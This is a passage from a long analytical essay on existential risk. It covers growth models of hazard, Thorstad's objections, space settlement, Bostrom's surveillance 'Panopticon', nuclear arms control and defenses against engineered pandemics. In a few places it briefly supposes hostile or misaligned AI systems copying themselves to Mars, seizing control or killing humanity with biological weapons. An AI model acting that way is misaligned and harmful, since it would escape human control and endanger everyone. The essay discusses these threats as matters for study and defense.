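In the simulation, however, humanity has only a 19.3 percent chance of avoiding self-destruction for good if the hazard today is 0.1 percent a year. Aschenbrenner also acknowledges that the curve takes hundreds or even thousands of years to unfold. The prediction is therefore hard to test, because someone who looked only at the few centuries around the present would probably see only rising risk.

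The outcome also depends on exponents that nobody has measured. At the low end of the range he considers, each 1 percent of population growth eventually produces 0.5 percent growth in output per person. In that case, with *ε* at 0.4, humanity has a chance of avoiding catastrophe if *β* is 0.3, but catastrophe is eventually certain if *β* is 0.25, because the danger grows with the economy faster than even an all-out safety effort could offset.

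The model also depends on a growing population, because more people means more researchers. Thorstad cites demographic projections that the population will shrink. AI could supply the missing researchers without being superintelligent, but ending the time of perils through wealth would then depend on AI.

### Does the argument survive Thorstad's objections?

Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils hypothesis, but he thinks it misidentifies the source of the danger. The people most worried about existential risk fear engineered pathogens and rogue AI, which come from new technology rather than consumption. A society could stop buying more goods and still learn to make a deadlier virus. He adds that replacing consumption with technology in the formula would not fix the proof, because technology is an input to both sectors.

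Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a different model in which technology drives the risk, and they believe it withstands Thorstad's criticism. The hazard rate is now:

*δ* × *A*^*α* × *x*^*β*

The level of technology, *A*, equals the most society could consume, and *x* is the fraction it does consume. Society gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for protection or by banning profitable but dangerous products. The exponents *α* and *β* measure how strongly the hazard responds to *A* and *x*.

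In their example, *α* is 1 and *β* is 2. If technology doubles and people consume everything they can, the hazard doubles. If they keep their old standard of living instead, *x* falls by half and so does the hazard, since 2 × (1/2)² is 1/2. They could consume up to 41 percent more than before without raising the hazard above its original level. A society with better technology can therefore become both richer and safer, even though every advance is dangerous in itself.

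The new simulation also starts from a hazard of 0.1 percent today but gives a 65 percent chance of long-term survival. The hazard peaks in about 25 years and eventually falls by about 0.4 percent a year, halving every 170 years or so. Neither the date of the peak nor the 65 percent is a forecast, because the parameters were partly chosen to make the curve easy to see on a graph. The gap between 19 and 65 percent mostly shows that the theory can determine little about the chance of survival without measurements.

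On this path, within two centuries of the peak, people would be giving up more than nine-tenths of what they could consume, although they would still consume about four times as much as they did at the peak. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the true figure is much higher, because Ord's estimate leaves out the cost of regulation and many efforts that also prevent smaller disasters. Even so, it is far below nine-tenths of the world's output.

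A more basic assumption is that *β* is larger than *α*, which means that a society can always reduce the hazard by spending its new wealth on safety. If *β* is no larger than *α*, people can avoid catastrophe only by letting their consumption fall toward zero. Bostrom's easy nuclear bomb is an extreme case, in which no affordable amount of spending is enough. So the model shows that risk could fall without superintelligence if protection remains affordable, but it excludes by assumption the kind of discovery that makes superintelligence seem necessary.

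Thorstad also doubts that safety research always makes people safer, using asteroids as an example. Stockpiling food would help some people survive an impact, but full protection requires a way to deflect the asteroid. Ord and others think developing this technology could be a mistake, because miners or armies might use it to send an asteroid toward the Earth. A sensible society could refuse to build it, but the original danger would remain. Asteroids contribute almost nothing to the total risk, so the example matters mainly if defenses against larger dangers could also create new ones, as might research that creates dangerous viruses to study them.

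His remaining objection is that both versions of the model assume a single planner who chooses how much the whole world spends on safety. Real governments face a public-goods problem, because a country that reduces existential risk pays the full cost but receives only part of the benefit. Each would therefore rather leave the work to others. Short election cycles and ordinary biases worsen the problem.

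Carl Shulman goes further in a criticism quoted in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the early draft. He objects that the model assumes away the problem of coordination by treating existential risk as the result of a collective choice between consumption and danger. A single planner would have no reason to aim nuclear missiles at itself, but rival governments aim them at each other and can buy more as they grow richer.

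Aschenbrenner acknowledged in the 2019 draft that actual spending on safety is unlikely to be optimal, but he hoped that future institutions would aim for the optimum. According to the later paper, if safety measures instead improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technology, faster progress can reduce humanity's chance of survival to zero. Wealth gives people a motive and the means to protect themselves, but someone still has to get governments to act together.

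Faster growth could shorten the dangerous period if they do. In Aschenbrenner's first simulation, doubling population growth for 30 years raises the chance of survival from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. A shorter period lowers state risk, but developing a technology sooner may not change transition risk, and rushing several introductions at once may increase it. The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner concludes that the safest rate of growth is typically positive. But a commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspects that hurrying is no longer a good strategy if the peak of the risk curve is high enough, as it might be with advanced AI.

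### Could humanity become wise enough?

Sagan hoped wisdom would catch up with power. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines an optimist who expects humanity's "sanity level" to rise this century, as prejudice recedes and people get used to thinking about global risks. Ord compares humanity to a young person who has not yet acquired virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. These are virtues of the civilization, so they might grow even if individuals stayed the same. For example, impatient voters can still set up a pension fund that plans for the next fifty years.

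Thorstad complains that these writers don't explain in any detail why humanity should become much wiser soon, or how its wisdom would reduce the risk by the huge factor that lasting safety requires. He tries to fill the gap by asking what unity could achieve. A government that cares only about its own citizens ignores most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. If a country has 5 percent of the world's population, merging it with all the others multiplies the number of people its government cares about by 20. Reducing existential risk would therefore become at most 20 times as important to that government, a far smaller change than the time of perils hypothesis needs.

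The figure of 20 is a little low for some major powers. Only India and China have more than 5 percent of the world's people, and the United States has about 4 percent, which gives a factor of about 24. For a country of eight million, the factor would be about a thousand. The larger problem is that Thorstad calculated how much the motive would change, not how much the risk would.

Motive alone would probably not be enough, as he argues. In the later growth model, with the example's parameters, valuing survival 20 times as much cuts the hazard by a factor of about 11 once a society has begun making sacrifices for safety. That would lower a background hazard of 0.08 percent a year to about 0.007 percent, still some 60 times the upper estimate for natural hazards.

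Thorstad's factor of 20 is a reasonable limit on how much more a united government would want to spend on safety, but unity could reduce some dangers by far more than that. If rival states truly merged, they would no longer have a reason for their arms race, however much or little the new government cared about existential risk. Other dangers would hardly change, because a lone attacker who wants to kill everyone would have the same motive under a single government.

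He is similarly doubtful about making governments more patient. He agrees that citizens' assemblies and official commissioners who speak for future generations have helped with climate policy, but he expects voters to reject a government that is much more patient than they are. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, halving the rate at which people discount the future has roughly the same effect on safety policy as doubling the level of technology, which takes about 35 years at 2 percent growth. Greater patience of this kind would therefore give safety policy a useful but one-time head start.

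Thorstad accepts that several virtues together might achieve what none could alone. Three independent improvements that each cut the hazard ninefold would bring it from 0.08 percent a year to roughly the natural level. Nobody has shown that even one improvement of that size is likely. Anyone who offers wisdom as an alternative to superintelligence has to describe the institutions that would embody it and explain why governments would accept them.

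### Would other planets be safer?

It is at least clear how space settlement could lower the risk. A catastrophe on one planet might leave the others unharmed, and settlements with different governments and values would be less likely to make the same fatal mistake. Ćirković defends settlement in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2019), a reply to Phil Torres, who had warned of its dangers. He finds Torres's Hobbesian picture of life in space unpersuasive, and worries more that such arguments will delay or prevent settlement. Taken literally, his title is a rival claim that humanity cannot survive in the long run without settling space. If that is true, a superintelligence that protected only the Earth would not be enough.

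Thorstad answers that settlement mainly protects against natural disasters. An asteroid is very unlikely to hit two planets in quick succession, but Ord puts all natural risk at only 1 in 10,000 per century, about 1/1,700 of his estimate of total risk. Settlement might also protect people from climate change, another small part of the total. Thorstad doubts that it would do much about the largest risks in Ord's estimate. He asks whether a superintelligent machine that had conquered the Earth would really "find itself stymied by a few stubborn Martian colonists", and whether terrorists who could kill everyone on one planet would be unable to carry their virus to the next.

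A virus seems less of a problem for space settlement than a hostile AI. A radio signal reaches Mars in minutes, so a hostile AI could try to copy itself there almost at once. A pathogen has to travel by spacecraft for months, which gives settlers time to learn of the outbreak and refuse to let the ship land. A virus that spread undetected for years could still get through. Engineered pandemics are the largest specific danger in the background risk, which excludes superintelligence, so settlement could reduce that risk more than Thorstad's answer suggests.

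Matthew Rendall defends settlement on other grounds in *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024). He argues that distance would make wars between planets difficult and pointless. He accepts that dangerous information, including a misaligned AI, could spread between settlements, but thinks some might deliberately cut themselves off to escape it. In his view, humanity could still have a long future even if only a minority survived and had only simple technology.

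This reply works only if the settlements fail independently. Suppose there are five, each with a one in six chance of destruction in a given century. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing all five is 1 in 7,776. If there is also a 1 in 100 chance of a catastrophe that reaches every settlement, the chance of losing all five rises to slightly above 1 in 100, and adding more settlements barely lowers it. Isolation is aimed directly at this shared risk, which makes it the most valuable part of Rendall's proposal.

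An isolated settlement must also make its own medicines, machine parts and computer chips, or it will fail soon after its suppliers do. No one lives on another planet yet, so settlements that could survive alone are probably a long way off. Ćirković notes that a civilization spread across many light-years might have years to prepare for a catastrophe approaching from another star, but Thorstad points out that humanity will not be so widely spread for many millennia. Some writers also expect space settlement to cause military conflict. Even if a settlement kept the species alive, it would not protect the people on Earth.

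### Shulman's list and the time it would take

Shulman expects the risk to fall through many developments at once. He listed seven in a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*. The last column below shows which of them would need advanced AI.

| Development | Main danger it would reduce | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology that protect people from natural disasters | Asteroids, volcanoes and natural pandemics | No |
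| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization everywhere | Natural and engineered diseases | No |
| Technology that protects neutral countries from nuclear winter | Nuclear war | No |
| Cheap local production with short supply chains | Collapse after any large disruption | Probably not, though automation would help |
| Space settlement | Disasters confined to one place | Probably not, though automation would help |
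| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI | Misaligned AI and many other threats | Yes |
| Stable policies, such as AI police that enforce treaties for billions of years | War and weapons of mass destruction | Yes, in his example |

Five of the seven developments could plausibly happen without superintelligence, but they address some risks better than others. On Ord's figures, the first three address at most about 40 percent of the background hazard, nearly all of it from engineered pandemics. Most of the remaining hazard comes from unforeseen technologies and a mixed group of risks that includes lasting tyranny. Local production and space settlement could help people recover from some of these disasters, but neither would free them from a stable worldwide tyranny. The two developments that rely on AI are the best suited to dangers nobody has identified.

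Shulman's argument does not require every item to succeed. He thinks civilization is more than 50 percent likely to reach some robustly safe state, and he cites the economist Martin Weitzman's work on why such a chance matters so much in the long run. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the risk drops to zero now and a 50 percent chance that it stays at 20 percent per century. Civilization then has a 55 percent chance of surviving a thousand years, and about nine-tenths of that chance comes from the case in which the risk drops to zero. People can therefore reasonably expect a long future without being certain which development will bring it about, or that any will.

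The remaining question is whether ending the danger in "a few centuries", as Shulman puts it, would be soon enough. The table shows the chance of catastrophe if the danger ends after 300 years.

| Hazard at the start | Stays constant, then disappears | Falls steadily to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% a year, from Ord's figures without AI | 21% | 11% |
| 20% per century, Thorstad's round number | 49% | 28% |

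In every case, civilization is more likely than not to survive. On Ord's figures, a steady three-century decline in risk, with AI left out, is about as dangerous as the one in ten risk he assigns to unaligned AI this century. So the slow way out of the time of perils is not obviously worse than the fast one if AI is ignored. But Shulman relies on aligned AI to block misaligned AI, and without it governments would have to spend three hundred years preventing anyone from building an unsafe superintelligence.

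## Surveillance, treaties and the control of nuclear weapons

Enforcing a worldwide ban on building unsafe superintelligence for three hundred years would take much stronger policing and much closer cooperation between countries than exist today. Bostrom argues that both would also protect civilization against most other dangerous inventions. People could develop both without superintelligence, but they might not do so in time, and the result might be a tyranny.

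### Policing people and governing states

Preventive policing would have to work almost every time, even against people who don't fear punishment. Global governance would have to bind states that have strong reasons to cheat on treaties or refuse to sign them. Bostrom's four types of vulnerability call for different mixtures of the two.

| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
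|---|---|---|
| Type-1: individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Essential | Needed if some states won't police their own people |
| Type-2a: powerful states have reason to strike | Little help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Type-2b: many small harms add up | Usually unnecessary | Needed if some states leave the effort to others |
| Type-0: a well-meant project goes wrong | Little help | Little help |

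Policing could make Type-2a dangers worse because a government that controls its people tightly can also fight harder. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at collecting taxes, conscripting soldiers and spreading propaganda. Type-2b harms such as emissions build up slowly, so a state can fine polluters afterward and tolerate a few who escape. The one exception he gives is a mob that keeps growing because it kills anyone who refuses to join, so the police would have to stop it early.

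Preventing one person from releasing a pathogen that could kill billions would require both capacities. A country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would be a haven for attackers who endangered everyone else. Bostrom compares such a country, however well run in other respects, to a failed state that shelters pirates. Other countries would want the power to compel it to monitor its citizens, and that power may be harder to accept than the surveillance itself.

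The global authority he has in mind would have to prevent wars between great powers, stop arms races in weapons of mass destruction and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave most other politics, such as schools and pensions, alone. The argument does not require it to be legitimate, so a single superpower would do if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. The record of voluntary cooperation is mixed. Countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol, but their efforts on global warming give him little confidence about harder problems.

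### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom illustrates very intensive policing with a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon", named after an eighteenth-century prison design that let a guard watch any inmate at any time. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. The tag uploads encrypted video and sound, and software classifies what the wearer is doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues.

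If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" watches it. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a drone, an inspector or armed police. People may take the tag off only where other sensors can see them, as they can in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide names and faces until they are needed for an investigation. Other people and programs monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

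He calculates that if the cost fell to about US$140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 percent of world output. For eight billion people, the total would be $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks the system might pay for itself, because it would nearly eliminate many crimes and so reduce spending on police, courts and prisons.

Societies might drift toward a universal surveillance system as tracking became cheaper and more convenient, or a government might build one in a hurry after an attack. A milder version would put tracking tags only on people who had already caused concern.

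### What present AI changes

Governments have long collected more information than anyone could read. The US agency FinCEN receives about four million reports of suspicious financial activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to the Complex Systems podcast episode *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*. Language models remove that limit because they extract meaning from data as well as capturing it, according to the magazine The Argument. The computer scientist David Bader said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points was once computationally impractical and that AI has made it easy.

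Using AI to monitor constant video is still fairly expensive. Companies charge for AI by the token, a small unit of text or image data. If one camera frame takes 1,000 tokens and a cheap model costs ten cents per million tokens, checking a frame every ten seconds would cost about $315 a year for each person. That is more than double Bostrom's figure, not counting tags or officers. A tenfold fall in prices would cut the cost to about $32. But ten seconds is long enough to miss a good deal, and checking every second would bring the cost back up to $315.

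Accuracy is harder to achieve. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada. Human reviewers closed the account but did not call the police, because they saw no credible and imminent plan. Eight months later, the user killed eight people in and around the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a school, according to the broadcaster DW. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that the company had since loosened its criteria and would now report such an account. She also said that the user had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police released the killer's name.

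The software had flagged the right person, and the failure came in interpreting the warning. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives examples of people mentioning violence for fictional, historical, political and personal reasons, and the company has to tell these apart from real threats.

Looser criteria catch more attackers but also more innocent people, and nobody outside OpenAI can yet say in what proportion. OpenAI reported possible violence to authorities more than 200 times between July and September 2026. It did not disclose how many cases led to charges, how many conversations it had screened, or how the total compared with earlier quarters (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). In one case it cited as a success, Brazilian police held a farmer for 54 days on suspicion of planning to kill his son. The farmer's lawyer denies that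 he is guilty.

### False alarms among eight billion people

Almost everyone under mass surveillance is innocent, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Better software can reduce this problem but not remove it.

Bostrom guesses that about one person in a million would commit mass murder if it were easy, which is 8,000 people worldwide. If each starts one attack at some point in the year, about 22 attacks begin every day. Suppose the software checks everyone daily and flags 99 percent of the attackers and 1 in 1,000 innocent people. Officers then review every flag, and they act against 99 percent of the flagged attackers and 1 percent of the flagged innocent people.

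| Stage | Innocent people per day | Attackers per day |
|---|---|---|
| Software checks everyone | 8 billion | 21.9 |
| Software raises a flag | 8 million | 21.7 |
| Officers act | 80,000 | 21.5 |

Each day, the software would raise twice as many flags as the number of reports FinCEN receives in a year. But the workload is manageable. Reviewing the flags at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts, or one for every 48,000 people.

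The burden on the innocent is heavier. Officers would question or detain about 3,700 innocent people for every attacker, or 29 million a year. Bostrom thinks that after an attack had destroyed a few great cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for each genuine plotter. To reach that ratio, the software and officers together could wrongly pick out no more than 1 innocent person in 3.7 million each day, rather than the 1 in 100,000 they pick out in this example.

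About 160 attackers a year would still get through, far too many if each could release a pathogen that kills billions. Repeated checks would help if an attack took weeks to prepare, but someone who fooled the software once could probably fool it again. A system that understood people much better could reduce both false alarms and missed attackers, whereas changing the threshold reduces one only by increasing the other.

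### Years to build, days of warning

Bostrom doubts that there would be time to set up so much surveillance after a specific danger appeared. A reliable monitoring system would take many years to build, and winning political support would take longer, but there might be only days or hours of warning. He imagines a laboratory publishing a paper, and a blogger explaining a week later how anyone could use the result to cause mass destruction.

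International agreements are slower still. Governments have to be persuaded to take part, and then they have to negotiate terms and set up institutions. By the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Some dangers would also be hard to discuss openly, because explaining why the controls were needed would reveal how to make the weapon. As a result, the public might not see the need for controls until it was too late.

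His compromise is to build the system in advance and keep it on standby, far below full power, so that the world has the capacity for preventive policing before it needs it. But engineers could not measure the false-alarm rate of a worldwide system that had never run, and its first real test would come during the emergency it was built for. Someone would also have to recognize the danger and switch the system on before the first attacker finished preparing.

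Politically, the weakness of a surveillance system is that a government could switch it on for a purpose other than the intended one. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government that panicked or meant harm could use them. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to use it that way.

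He replies that if people are likely to build mass surveillance anyway after a terrible attack, starting a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one built in fear. That could lower the overall risk of tyranny. But this assumes that a crisis would otherwise lead to such a system, and that politicians in a crisis would leave the careful project's safeguards in place.

### Nuclear weapons as a historical test

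Nuclear weapons are the closest thing we have to a test of whether ordinary institutions can contain a technology that nobody can defend against. No country has a reliable shield against a large missile attack, and Bostrom acknowledges that building one may be impossible. The world has also never had the two capacities he describes, highly effective preventive policing and strong global governance. Yet nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and only nine states have them.

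Deterrence usually gets much of the credit for preventing nuclear war, and it requires weapons that can survive a surprise attack. These included missile submarines, bombers that the United States for a time kept constantly in the air, and truck-mounted missiles that the Soviet Union added in 1985. Keeping bombers in the air was expensive and made accidents more likely.

Controls on materials have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Weapons-grade uranium and plutonium usually come from large, specialized plants, so inspectors know what to look for. Most countries have promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material.

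Other treaties and the end of the Cold War helped the superpowers reduce their arsenals. The number of warheads in the world fell 83 percent, from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,187 in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda 2026, *World nuclear forces*).

Both methods suit threats from a few governments, which want to survive and which a victim could identify. The nuclear record is therefore reason to hope that new weapons can be controlled if only states can build them, but it provides little evidence about a weapon that anyone could make at home.

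### How much of it was luck?

Historians have found many occasions when accidents or crises seem to have brought nuclear war close. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, the plotters held all three briefcases that controlled the Soviet arsenal. A former commander of the US Pacific Fleet recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where the Soviet submarines were, so the retaliation that deterrence depended on may have been less certain than people believed.

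Experts disagree about how much danger these episodes show. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on near misses, that the superpowers had less than a 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller believe the danger was always very low.

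A 50 percent chance of avoiding nuclear war between 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, and 1991 corresponds to a hazard rate of about 1.65 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without a nuclear war is 26 percent. At 0.1 percent a year, it is 92 percent. The absence of nuclear war therefore favors the lower rate, but only by about 3.5 to 1, which is not enough on its own to outweigh strong prior reasons for believing the higher one.

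Survivorship bias may weaken the evidence further, because people can look back on a peaceful history only if they are alive. If a nuclear war would have left a tenth as many people alive today, one way of correcting for this bias, which philosophers dispute, shrinks the evidence for the lower hazard from 3.5:1 to about 1.3:1. The correction matters much less for smaller wars. Nearly everyone would have survived the use of a single nuclear bomb on a battlefield, and no one has used one that way since 1945 either.

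All of this concerns nuclear war, which could devastate civilization without ending it. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at 1 in 1,000 per century. An annual risk of 1.65 percent would mean an 81 percent chance of nuclear war in a century. Both figures can be right only if humanity would almost always recover from such a war.

### Arms control in 2026

Lasting safety requires risk to keep falling, but nuclear policy is now moving in the opposite direction. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 with no successor. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Trump turned down President Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's main limits while the two countries negotiated. His secretary of state wanted an agreement that included China, but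 by December no negotiations had begun with either Russia or China.

Trump, Xi and Putin met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026), and Putin said the declaration would not force any country to comply. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) traces the statement on nuclear war to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, who made it 41 years earlier. The Arms Control Association says the three countries, with Britain and France, have held formal talks on nuclear matters since 2010 without any tangible result on disarmament. This supports Bostrom's fear that diplomacy would be too slow for a danger that gave a few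 days' warning.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still declining, but the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these are on high alert, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026) by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. All nine nuclear states are modernizing their arsenals. SIPRI's analysts also warn, in a report described by The Washington Times (2026), that influential figures, including some world leaders, are promoting nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack. More countries may want them as a result.

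New technology could weaken deterrence as well. Bostrom mentions research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI are making it easier to find hidden weapons, especially those of states with small arsenals. A country that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack has more reason to launch them early.

So ordinary institutions have held a severe danger in check for eight decades without a shield or superintelligence, but they have not brought it close to zero. That doesn't mean only a superintelligence could do better. The Arms Control Association proposes that the five countries freeze the size of their nuclear forces and that the United States and Russia resume talks on a new treaty. Governments already know how to do both but lack the will, which a superintelligence with no power over them might not supply.

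### When the remedy is itself a catastrophe

A world government with universal surveillance looks like an effective way to create a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. Past tyrannies have usually fallen to foreign armies, rebellions or splits among the rulers. A world government would have no foreign enemies, and universal surveillance would expose rebels before they could organize. Bostrom warns that if such a government were captured by a harmful ideology or interest group, it might never allow the political experiments that could show people a better way.

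Automation weakens another safeguard, which is that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. A system that needs only one officer for every 48,000 people depends on far fewer such people. Bostrom considers the extreme case, in which a ruler has an AI police force to crush resistance and robots to do the work. He argues that this ruler could kill much of the population without losing power, but might have less reason to do it, since the police would keep him safe and the robots would make him rich.

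On Ord's figures, the background risk excluding AI is about 0.08 percent a year. Even a system that removed all of that risk would do more harm than good if it added more than a 1 in 1,250 chance of permanent tyranny each year. Nobody knows how to estimate that chance to within a factor of ten, let alone keep it below that limit for centuries.

A dispute in early 2026 showed how weak the existing safeguards are. A supplier can check a government by refusing to do what it asks, but only until another supplier agrees. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its AI for mass surveillance of people in the United States. The Hill reported that Anthropic lost a government contract as a result, and that a legal battle followed after officials designated the company a threat to national security. OpenAI made its own agreement with the department. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and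 a crazy weekend* (2026), a Windows on Theory post by someone involved on OpenAI's side, says both parties understood that OpenAI's models would not do this kind of work. The post also concedes that overreach is hard to detect from outside, and that the public might never have learned of the National Security Agency's overreach without Edward Snowden's leaks.

### Narrower and more decentralized controls

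Critics of the Panopticon could support something between total surveillance and none. Bostrom himself suggests "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must give permission before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. If a would-be tyrant had a 10 percent chance of corrupting each of five independent bodies, the chance of corrupting all five would be 1 in 100,000. However, the bodies might not stay independent, and any of them could block action in an emergency.

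Leaving surveillance to separate countries would also make a worldwide tyranny less likely. Suppose a surveillance system has a 1 percent chance each year of falling into a tyrant's hands. A single world system would more likely than not be captured within 69 years, whereas a hundred independent national systems would almost never all be captured together. But separate systems would be weaker against a pathogen, which has to get past only one of them. If each of the hundred had a 1 percent chance per year of missing such an attack, the chance that at least one missed it in a given year would be 63 percent.

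Watching fewer people reduces false alarms. In the earlier example, suppose officials monitored only eight million people, and this group included 80 percent of the attackers. Instead of acting against 80,000 innocent people a day, officers would act against about 80, or fewer than five for each attacker. But 1,600 attackers a year would go unmonitored, which would be disastrous if their weapon needed only glass and a battery.

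When a weapon depends on a scarce material or machine, inspectors can monitor it and leave most people alone. Nuclear safeguards already work this way. Inspectors count uranium and plutonium, the country under inspection knows what they are allowed to see, and a corrupt inspector gains no power over the population. Countries can also verify such controls without a world government by checking one another. These controls would reduce the danger from some weapons with a much smaller risk of tyranny, though they are not the general defense that Bostrom wants.

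## Defenses against engineered pandemics

Making a pathogen requires nothing as scarce as plutonium, so inspectors cannot prevent pandemics just by tracking materials. But a pandemic pathogen has to spread from person to person, and ultraviolet lamps, air filters and early warnings can make that harder no matter who released it. These defenses do not need to identify attackers, so they carry little of the risk of tyranny that comes with mass surveillance.

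Engineered pandemics are also a fair test of ordinary defenses, because specialists already understand how diseases spread. If these defenses cannot protect against engineered pandemics, they probably cannot protect against less familiar threats.

### Shulman's world without pandemics

Carl Shulman's *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020) argues that humanity could eventually contain any new pandemic or biological attack immediately, using genetic sequencing, physical barriers, sterilization and robots. All of these already exist in some form.

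Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as a bottle of sewage, so it can reveal an organism that nobody was looking for. Shulman expects prices to keep falling until many countries can monitor continuously, probably by 2050. Monitoring might eventually extend to single buildings, using the water that collects in their air-conditioning systems. Once officials know who is infected, they can isolate those people. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Italian town of Vò tested everyone and found that 3 percent had the virus. Ten days later the figure was 0.3 percent, and then it fell to zero.

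He models barriers on BSL-4 laboratories, the highest grade of biological laboratory, where filters clean the air and workers wear sealed suits. These laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, about the same as a home in San Francisco, and he thinks mass production would cut the cost severalfold.

These defenses work against any pathogen, people can install them before an attack, and attackers learn very little from them. Much other research helps both sides. Shulman points out that a technology with a 60 percent chance of doing some good and a 40 percent chance of doing equal harm has an expected value of only a fifth of that good.

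In this argument, detection does not require advanced AI, but the barriers mostly do. Shulman guesses that some rich countries could live behind BSL-4 barriers with today's technology if they had years of warning and mobilized as they did for the Second World War, but he does not expect them to spend that much on a speculative danger. They might build the barriers in advance if AI and robotics made them many times richer, and robots could then also do the jobs that would expose people to infection. AI could make this possible without being superintelligent. He also hopes that governments will spend more as the threat becomes more obvious.

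Even very good barriers leak. BSL-4 laboratories have about one accident per several hundred worker-years. At one breach per 300 person-years, a sealed city of a million people would have about nine breaches a day, so it would also need a way to stop each breach from becoming an epidemic.

### How much protection stops an epidemic

The *reproduction number* is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Defenses can therefore end an outbreak without blocking every infection, as long as they keep the number below 1.

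Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) estimates how much such defenses could reduce the spread of airborne disease. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, was responding to a scenario in which a hostile AI kills humanity with biological weapons. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold, tests that immediately detect infection threefold, and stronger immune defenses in the airways by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these give an 18-fold reduction, near the top of his overall range of 10 to 20.

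Suppose a new disease has a reproduction number of 5 and each person passes it on about five days after catching it. An 18-fold cut in transmission lowers the number to 0.28. If people adopt the measures only partially and the cut is fourfold, the number is 1.25 and the disease still spreads. The table uses the simplest epidemic model, in which everyone mixes evenly and nobody catches the disease twice.

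| Cut in transmission | Reproduction number | Time from one case to a million new cases every five days | Share of people who eventually catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 43 days | 99% |
| 2.9-fold | 1.74 | 125 days | 71% |
| Fourfold | 1.25 | 310 days | 37% |
| 18-fold | 0.28 | Never | Almost nobody |

A fourfold cut would give about nine months to make a vaccine. Without one, a disease that killed half the people it infected would still kill 19 percent of humanity, above Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation but far short of extinction.

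Buterin says his measures would stop even measles. The reproduction number of measles is usually estimated at 12 to 18, so an 18-fold cut in transmission would be just enough in the worst case, while a tenfold cut would leave the disease spreading.

Multiplying the three factors assumes that every measure covers every encounter in which people might infect each other. If each covers a random half of these encounters, together they cut transmission only 2.9-fold. Holding the example disease's reproduction number at 1 would take about 70 percent coverage for each measure. Coverage is unlikely to be random, though, because a town that can't afford lamps probably can't afford constant testing either. If the same places lack all three measures, the necessary coverage rises to 85 percent.

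The factors also depend on the disease. In the standard model of airborne infection, someone who inhales an average of *d* infectious doses has a 1 − e^(−*d*) chance of catching the disease. Cutting *d* fourfold from 0.4 to 0.1 lowers that chance almost fourfold, from 33 to 10 percent, but cutting it from 4 to 1 lowers the chance only from 98 to 63 percent. Cleaner air therefore gives less protection against more contagious diseases, at least in rooms where people spend a long time with someone infectious.

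### Cleaning the air

Engineers measure air cleaning in *equivalent air changes per hour*. One equivalent air change removes or inactivates as much virus as blowing in a roomful of fresh air would. In a well-mixed room, going from two changes an hour to eight cuts the amount of virus in the air to a quarter, ignoring what people breathe directly into one another's faces.

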